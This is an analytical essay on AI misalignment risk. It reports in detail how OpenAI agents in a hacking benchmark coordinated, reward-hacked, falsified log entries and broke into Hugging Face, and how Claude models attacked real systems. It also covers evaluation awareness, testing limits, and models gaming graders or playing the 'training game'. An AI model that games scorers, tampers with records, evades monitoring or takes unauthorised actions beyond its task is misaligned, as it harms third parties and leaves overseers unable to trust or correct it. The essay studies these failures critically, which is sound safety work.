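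OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. Some found they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and never planned to release. Nearly all the others ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the one already available to the public.

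The agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag.

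OpenAI (2026) first announced that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the agents' methods. The agents could have submitted their flags days earlier, so the attack gained them nothing.

This was reward hacking on a larger scale than OpenAI had seen before, and training had contributed to it. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training by going outside the limits of a task. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no setting for this. The agent took control of the computer and changed the time, and training then reinforced this. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

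The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. One agent stopped because it had no instruction to harm real systems, but continued after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". The episode therefore counts as misalignment even under DeepMind's narrower definition.

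At least a fifth of the agents studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small and apparently made as tests. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. This conclusion is less certain because the investigators had too much material to read themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

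### The damage

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used exposed login details to enter accounts on four other online services. Separately, they gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. But the company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. This was serious harm to one company, but far short of a catastrophe.

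Chance may have helped limit the incident. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended the agents' runs, and found no sign that the agents had expected it. Activity fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. It reported the attack to the police and wondered publicly whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its restrictions bypassed or an open-weight model with none. Both guesses assumed misuse. This case fits Ngo's claim that misuse and misalignment can look identical to a defender. Measures against misuse also hindered the defence. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs because their filters could not distinguish a victim from a hacker, so Hugging Face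 used an open-weight model instead.

### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another during training and reached the internet | A team at OpenAI noticed some of this |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal network during a test | Staff investigated an alert, traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
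| 4–6 July | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and blocked the methods it knew about |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | OpenAI had just restarted its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack, locked the agents out and announced the break-in on 16 July |
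| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI received another alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | None known after the shutdown | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day |

On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The company's poor monitoring was only part of the problem. The staff who handled the June alert knew that agents were using a message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not understand that the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the episode as a security fault, made a repair that removed the board as a side effect, and restarted the tests.

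The delay may also have made the research model worse. OpenAI was training it while the first message board and the unintended route to the internet were open, so the model could practise using both. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signs. Nobody there wanted the attack, but the company looks at least careless, so the incident is a better example of harm without malice than of harm despite reasonable care.

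### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI withdrew ExploitGym, shut down the research model and its close relatives, and locked away their weights. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

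These measures address both the model's behaviour and the weakness of its surroundings. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

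### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real systems in six of those runs, affecting three organisations. It published the findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Anthropic and Irregular, which helps Anthropic run such tests, had intended the models to attack fictional targets. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models could reach the internet. Anthropic had also left out its usual filters and monitoring against misuse, though the models had received their normal safety training.

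| Model | What it did | What it did on signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target, taking credentials and reaching several hundred rows of data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but did not stop for that reason |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company | Persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation |
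| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped the attack |

The six runs were about one in every 23,500 reviewed. This is the rate of unauthorised access under these conditions, and it does not measure the chance of a catastrophe. But a leading company runs so many tests that it should expect even quite rare faults to appear.

Nobody caught these faults for some time, and the earliest dated from April, about three months before the review. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught them.

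At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It had told the models that everything around them was simulated, and it saw no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own. This is a fair defence of a model that never suspected its target was real, but a weaker defence of Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real and carried on.

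Anthropic later took a harsher view and treated the behaviour as severe misalignment. It has since added a test that recreates the problem with a deliberately misconfigured exercise that has no permitted solution. The newest of the three models behaved best, which may mean that alignment training is improving, but the comparison was not controlled because each model was in a different situation.

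Another case weakens the explanation that the models didn't know where they were. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### OpenAI's six reports

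On 16 September OpenAI published six more reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour, all from training or evaluation. In one, an unreleased research model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore its normal constraints. In another, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, because it needed a web page to cite. ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) describes both.

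OpenAI published the reports along with a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment. The framework covers new ways that models act without permission, coordinate with one another or evade oversight. An analyst told ABC News that this was a step in the right direction, but that the process was still internal and voluntary.

The six reports show that the Hugging Face attack was not the only time an OpenAI model had ignored its limits. They cannot show how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and nobody outside the company knows how many it looked through. OpenAI itself warned that the reports do not reflect how often misalignment occurs, as Kobie (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

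### Would the usual safeguards have stopped the attack?

The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence for the first two premises of the no-malicious-actor argument. Hundreds of agents did something that would have been a serious crime if people had done it, although their developer had only wanted to take a measurement. No criminal had directed the agents, and no rival had tampered with their training.

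The Hugging Face hack is much weaker evidence about ordinary deployments. OpenAI had asked these agents to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face, and searching software for flaws is already close to attacking it. A model that drafts letters or sorts invoices has less reason to start an attack. The agents' goal was also only to pass a test, and their reasoning shows no plan to take power or to survive after the test ended.

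OpenAI also thinks its production safeguards would have helped. In experiments after the attack, it found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. OpenAI says its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

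The company ran these tests itself and had already improved its monitors by studying this attack, so the monitors may work less well on a fault nobody has seen before. A hundredfold reduction would also not guarantee safety. It would cut 700 attackers to about seven, and a single agent found the credentials that the others used. But the attack depended on hundreds of agents sharing their work, and seven might never have got that far.

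OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Its staff understood roughly what was happening but let the test go on.

### Testing as a source of risk

ExploitGym was a test, not a deployment, so the risk in the third premise begins earlier than the premise says. A developer who never releases a model still takes some risk by training and testing it with real tools.

Part of this risk is inherent in testing. To learn the most a model can do, the developer has to remove filters, set very hard tasks and allow plenty of time before anyone knows how dangerous the model is. Skipping the tests would be worse, since the company would then release or use the model without knowing this. Much of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack had also appeared in training, before this test began.

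Other parts of the risk were avoidable. OpenAI needed to switch off its filters to measure hacking ability, but it could have monitored the agents' reasoning without changing what the model could do. It could also have removed exercises that no model had solved, or rewarded agents for giving up on them. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems used in nuclear plants, told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed, because the agents could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

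A developer could do the same for its most dangerous tests, though they would be somewhat slower and less realistic. This would be much harder for internal deployment, because an agent that writes a company's code needs access to the company's systems to be useful.

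## How much can testing before release establish?

An obvious reply to the no-malicious-actor argument is that competent developers would find a dangerous fault before they released the system. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this case in 2019 in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He considers the story of an AI that is told to make paper clips and turns everything, including people, into paper clips. Pinker argues that the story assumes engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe "without testing how it works", and a machine that can rearrange matter but cannot work out what its makers meant. In practice, he argues, engineers develop AI step by step like any other technology, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it.

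Pinker's evidence comes from other industries. Early in the 20th century, Western societies tolerated very high numbers of deaths in factories, homes and transport. Governments and engineers then studied the accident statistics, wrote regulations and changed designs. Death rates from these accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks, and often by 99%. Pinker sees no reason why AI developers would suddenly abandon this culture of safety.

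Under the no-malicious-actor argument, developers can test as much as they like and may still miss something, so pointing to their testing only answers people who imagine them giving power to an untested machine. OpenAI put a GPT-4o update that flattered users through four kinds of check and released it anyway. Much of the fall in accident deaths also came from studying past accidents, which wouldn't be possible after a catastrophe that left nobody able to learn from it.

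Pinker was largely right that capable systems would understand what people mean. But he also insists that being smart "is not the same as wanting something", which weakens his argument here, because a system can understand what people mean without wanting to do it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face understood that the attack was outside their task and carried it out anyway.

### What developers test for

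Leading developers now test for misalignment as well as dangerous abilities. In a behavioural evaluation, testers put a model in an invented situation and record what it does. The examples in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, include coding tasks that a model cannot complete honestly and tests for scheming, which means secretly working against the developer's wishes. In an automated audit, an AI model searches large numbers of conversations for misbehaviour, including kinds nobody had thought to list.

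Developers also let outsiders test their models. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

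If a model misbehaves in a fifth of runs, the chance that 43 independent runs all look clean is less than 1 in 10,000. Testers are therefore very unlikely to miss a fault this common, as long as their test creates the kind of situation that brings it out. Rare faults are much harder to find.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose that a model has the same probability *p* of a serious failure each time someone uses it, and that testers run *n* independent trials without seeing one. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 95% confidence, the testers can rule out any value of *p* that would have made a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies

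(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Ten thousand trials without a failure still allow a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a billion times a day, that could mean 300,000 failures a day.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still allowed | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses |
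|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

These figures are upper limits. The true failure rate may be zero, and the testers may have other reasons to think it is low. But the limits still matter, because a failure that happens once in a million uses has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 trials, yet would happen about a thousand times a day in a system used a billion times a day.

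A thousand failures a day would be a nuisance if they were rude answers but a crisis if they were break-ins, and few of either kind would ever become a catastrophe. The calculation supports premise 3, that every deployment carries some risk, but only in the weak sense in which every flight does.

The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure and that the trials resemble real use. Running more trials of the same kind does not make either assumption true. The count applies to one version of a model, so after an update, the old trials are evidence about the new version only if the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

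### What aviation had already learned

Engineers met the same problem decades ago in aircraft software, where a single failure can kill hundreds of people. In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that demonstrating failure probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion would take an impractical amount of statistical testing. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 342 years.

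Butler and Finelli looked at two possible shortcuts. The first, reliability growth modelling, extrapolates from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but they found that it also needs too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the others can outvote one that goes wrong. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 uses, and do so independently, they will fail together only once in ten billion. But different teams may make the same mistake on the same hard case. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could confirm independence at this level by experiment, since that would take about as much testing as the original problem. A developer who relies on one AI model to catch the failures of another faces the same difficulty.

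Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem by asking what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and treats every rate as equally likely. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability that the program will run for another *s* hours without one is

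*t* / (*t* + *s*).

A program that has run for a thousand hours without failure thus has only an even chance of running without failure for the next thousand. By the same formula, a model that has been used 10,000 times without failure has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting a billion more uses without one.

That is usually too gloomy, because people rarely start with no opinion. They know something about who built the system and how. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such knowledge counts. They thought that combining testing with good engineering practice and analysis of a system's structure could support stronger claims than any one of them alone, but not the very strongest. They did this work because some safety-critical systems were required to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour, as they recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011).

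Flying nevertheless became very safe without engineers testing aircraft software to the required level. *Design for Validation*, by Johnson and Butler, reports that the British regulator certified the Airbus A320 while admitting that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software. The paper recommends building systems that engineers can analyse, with few interacting parts, simple interactions and a design that suits mathematical proof. A large AI model has billions of interacting weights, and nobody has written an exact specification of how it should behave. Pinker's comparison with other industries is therefore less comforting than it looks, because AI developers cannot yet use one of the main methods aircraft engineers have for establishing safety beyond what tests can show.

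A standard of one failure in a billion is relevant when a single failure could be catastrophic. It would be far too strict for most uses of AI, such as drafting letters.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

The 3/*n* rule counts each trial only as a pass or a failure. Testers can learn more from a trial if they measure how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will respond to it with the unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 will probably look safe if testers try the request once, but the request's elicitation probability is 0.001.

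Some queries are far riskier than others, and a large deployment will include riskier ones than a small test. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found that the risk from the worst query grows in a fairly regular way. The probability that this query elicits the harmful behavior can be written as 10^−*k*, where a smaller *k* means a greater risk. Each time the number of queries rises tenfold, *k* shrinks by roughly the same proportion.

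Suppose, to use invented figures, that the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (*k* = 6), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (*k* = 4). A tenfold increase in the number of queries has reduced *k* by a third. If the pattern holds, *k* will be about 2.67 for the riskiest query in 10,000, or a probability of about 1 in 460. For the riskiest in 100,000, the probability will be about 1 in 60. A developer who has tested only 1,000 queries, and may not have seen a single bad answer, can therefore forecast the higher risks that are likely to appear among many more queries.

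To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues convert the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test to a logarithmic scale and fit a line to them. They justify the line with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

The first test of the method used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 queries, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of those cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but such a forecast is much more useful than knowing only that nothing has gone wrong yet.

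To test forecasts of misalignment, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. They had the model choose between two actions, one of which would increase its power, help it avoid being switched off, or move its weights or other important information elsewhere. Their forecasts of the probability of the bad choice under the worst instructions were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on the questions that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than the good one. They warn that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

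The 1993 results still apply to their method, because it makes up for missing trials by assuming that a trend continues. They checked the trend only for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test, and drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. A failure that depends on a situation missing from the test may not follow the trend.

### Replaying real conversations

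Developers can make tests resemble real use by building them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, delete the old model's last answer, and have the new model write another. An AI grader counts how often the new answers show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers use these counts to forecast the model's behaviour after release, then check the forecast by making the same count on real conversations with the released model.

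They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the results. They could compare replay with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts only for forbidden content, such as sexual material. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. Replay's predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

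For GPT-5.4, however, replay did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay was most useful for the rates that had changed, but many hardly had. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues mostly blame differences between their replay software and the real service, which they say they have since fixed.

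Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence for the method. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated audit detected it when they later applied the audit to a replay for that model. OpenAI could therefore have found the fault before release without anyone having thought of it in advance. This is an advance on tests that look only for known faults, but it is a single example, and the fault was fairly common.

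Agents are harder to replay because they act on files, networks and other software, and running an unreleased one on live systems would be dangerous. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model simulate those systems' responses, with help from the original record and a copy of the code. They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have that help, the figure was 11.6%.

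Independent researchers can also use a version of the method to check, at least roughly, a developer's claims about ordinary chat. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's private data.

Replaying past conversations can only cover situations that people have already put a model in. A more capable model will get new jobs and new permissions, where an unfamiliar fault is most likely to matter. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%.

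### When a model can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 by showing separate copies of the model complete records of its work and asking whether each record came from a test or real use. They also counted how often the model's written reasoning dealt with how people were overseeing or judging it.

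| Where the record came from | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | Almost 100% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |
| Mathematics competition questions | 99.9% | 1.5% |

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or may notice without behaving differently. In 27% of the scheming tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated, compared with about 0.02% of real conversations. The researchers' monitors also judged that this awareness affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations.

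The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate under test conditions. That bound also applies in real use if the model behaves the same way there. But if the model's behaviour depends on whether it classifies its situation as a test, even a billion more trials of the same kind would leave the failure rate in real use unknown.

Tests can make a model look either worse or better than it is in use. A model that treats everything as an exercise may do things in a test that it would never do if it thought the situation was real, and Mythos 5 attacked real systems after concluding that they were simulated. For safety, the worrying case is a model that behaves better in tests than in use.

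Anthropic and the AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, the two organisations disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models detected the evaluation. Good behaviour in the test is compatible with both explanations.

Training causes a similar problem. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, points out that companies report their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to game those benchmarks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

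Replay largely avoids evaluation awareness in ordinary chat, as the table shows, but it helps less with the behaviour that would matter most. OpenAI has millions of real requests for recipes and homework to draw on, but no real cases in which a model could have taken control of a data centre. Testers have to invent those situations, and models recognise invented situations as tests.

### METR's verdict on Anthropic's evidence

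Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries to reach an overall judgement from evidence of this kind. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit the harm from faults that appear only in particular contexts. The evidence includes tests of the models, experience with earlier ones, and experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

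According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from its previous rating of "very low".

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

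The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic and METR thus agree on the level of risk, but METR's reason for thinking it low, the models' limited ability, is less durable. Good alignment might carry over to a more capable model trained in the same way, but limited ability will not, because developers are working to remove the limits. Those limits are also becoming harder to measure. According to the commentary on Anthropic's report, the company's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate AI research have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to register further progress.

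Giving outside evaluators more access helps, but they may not be able to publish everything they find. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Other researchers have to rely on METR's judgment of how strong that evidence was.

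Evidence of this quality is still good enough for many decisions. Tests can catch a common fault before release, and replay can show that a known fault is about to become more frequent. If a model does well in both, a developer can reasonably give it work where mistakes are limited and easy to undo. Work where a single failure could be catastrophic needs protection that holds even if the tests missed something, such as permissions too narrow for the model to do much damage.

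## Does choosing among models favour safe ones?

One reply to the no-malicious-actor argument is that even if training sometimes produces models with unintended aims, such models should become rarer because people keep choosing the better-behaved ones. Developers train many versions of a model and discard those that misbehave, and even an imperfect test can help them choose. Customers leave products they cannot rely on, and each new generation of models builds on whatever worked in the last.

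Animal breeding shows how well selection can work. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev allowed only the tamest of his silver foxes to breed, which he could do without knowing which genes made a fox tame. Within a few decades, most of their descendants were friendly to people.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two AI researchers, argued in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* that developers have much more power over a model than people have over animals or one another. Developers can read and change every weight, decide what the model sees in training, and run it through the same situation thousands of times. Pope and Belrose also expect training to remove a secret plan that does not improve a model's scores, because training adjusts all the weights. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, reports that they put the risk of human extinction from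 AI at about 1%. He is much more pessimistic, and objects that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain's own learning erasing it. How far this objection applies depends on whether future systems learn as brains do.

The reply also works only if models keep behaving well as they become more capable. Some researchers fear a "sharp left turn", in which a system suddenly becomes much more capable across many domains and departs from human values. Pope won a $50,000 prize in 2023 for an essay disputing this, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. One reader of Byrnes's post was optimistic about systems not much smarter than the smartest people, but could not tell whether the essay was also meant to cover far smarter ones.

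### How much screening helps

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, 10% of them are misaligned, and 95% of the aligned ones pass a safety test. The table shows the results for tests of different quality.

| Share of misaligned models the test catches | Misaligned models that pass | Sound models that pass | Misaligned share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
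| 30% | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
| 5% | 95 | 855 | 10% |
| 1% | 99 | 855 | 10.4% |

The good test makes misaligned models much rarer, and the mediocre one helps a little. The third test is useless because it rejects sound models just as often as misaligned ones. The last makes matters slightly worse. In general,

odds of misalignment after passing = odds before × (pass rate of misaligned models ÷ pass rate of sound models).

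With the good test, this gives 1/9 × 0.10/0.95, or about 0.012.

A second test of the same quality would lower the misaligned share to about 0.1% if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. But if it missed the same ten misaligned models, it would reject only sound ones, and the share would stay at about 1.2%.

A misaligned model can also pass a good test after repeated attempts. Suppose a developer keeps reworking the model without removing the fault, and the test has an independent 90% chance of catching each version. The chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

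### Picking the highest score

Developers may instead pick the candidate with the highest score. Let each candidate's score be its true quality plus a random measurement error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed (they follow the usual bell curve), then on average

real advantage = measured advantage × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error),

where both advantages are relative to the average candidate. If the two variances are equal, only half the winner's measured advantage is real.

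For example, suppose quality and error each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best-scoring of ten candidates will score about 21.8 points above the average, but its true quality will be only about 10.9 points above. Choosing it is still much better than choosing at random, but a developer who needed a model at least 15 points better than average would think it had one and would usually be wrong.

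This calculation assumes that errors are random and that very large ones are rare. If a few candidates have learned to fool the scorer, the errors in their scores may be huge, and adding more candidates makes it more likely that one that fools the scorer wins.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. Cheating inflated some models' pass rates as much as fivefold. A buyer who compared only pass rates could easily have chosen a model that scored well because it cheated.

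### When the score rewards seeming aligned

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes a harder case, in which the model being judged deliberately causes the errors. An imaginary company called Magma trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, using human ratings and other measures, until Alex can do scientific research by itself. Cotra assumes that Magma builds the most powerful model it can, that this training method is enough to make Alex extremely capable, and that Magma takes only basic precautions against an AI takeover. She concludes that a takeover would be more likely than not under these assumptions, but does not claim that companies would behave this way.

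Alex comes to understand that it is a model in training and learns what its raters like. As in Karnofsky's example of the mistaken rater, honesty does not always score best. The strategy that earns the most reward is to do whatever will look best, which Cotra calls playing the training game. Honesty can at best earn the same reward, and only if Magma has removed every situation in which Alex could see that deception would earn more.

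Cotra expects more careful raters, traps and penalties to make Alex behave well in everyday situations. But if Magma penalises a failed attempt to seize control, she thinks this "would likely select for patience".

The comparison with domesticated animals is weaker for a capable model, because it can read about how developers test and train models, while Belyaev's foxes presumably did not know what he was selecting for. Cotra notes that even most dogs seem to understand that stealing food is less risky when nobody is looking. A breeder who kept only the dogs that nobody had caught stealing would favour dogs that don't steal, but also dogs that steal only when unobserved.

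Pope and Belrose expect training to remove a secret plan because the plan is useless for the tasks. But Alex's attention to its raters is useful on almost every task, so training would strengthen it. Cotra considers the reply that training might still favour honesty because honesty is simpler. She thinks it is dangerous to bet that training will be powerful enough to produce a transformative system yet too weak to find a strategy that reliably earns more reward.

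Some recent experiments support parts of her account. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes one in which OpenAI's o3 model paid more and more attention to its grader during a reinforcement learning run. In another, models based on Claude judged behaviour, and they knowingly gave the wrong label up to 86% of the time when the right one would have trained away behaviour they endorsed. A developer who relies on such judges may let a model's preferences influence which behaviour survives.

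Neither result shows a model waiting for a chance to seize power, and the leading companies now do more than Cotra's Magma. She was not confident even in her conditional conclusion. She also thought optimists and pessimists might continue to interpret the same clean test results in opposite ways.

### How much do models differ?

Choosing among models can favour safe ones only if some models are safer than others, and the differences are large. On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary they should respect. The tracker gives the average share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. The table combines these results with figures from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI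 and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

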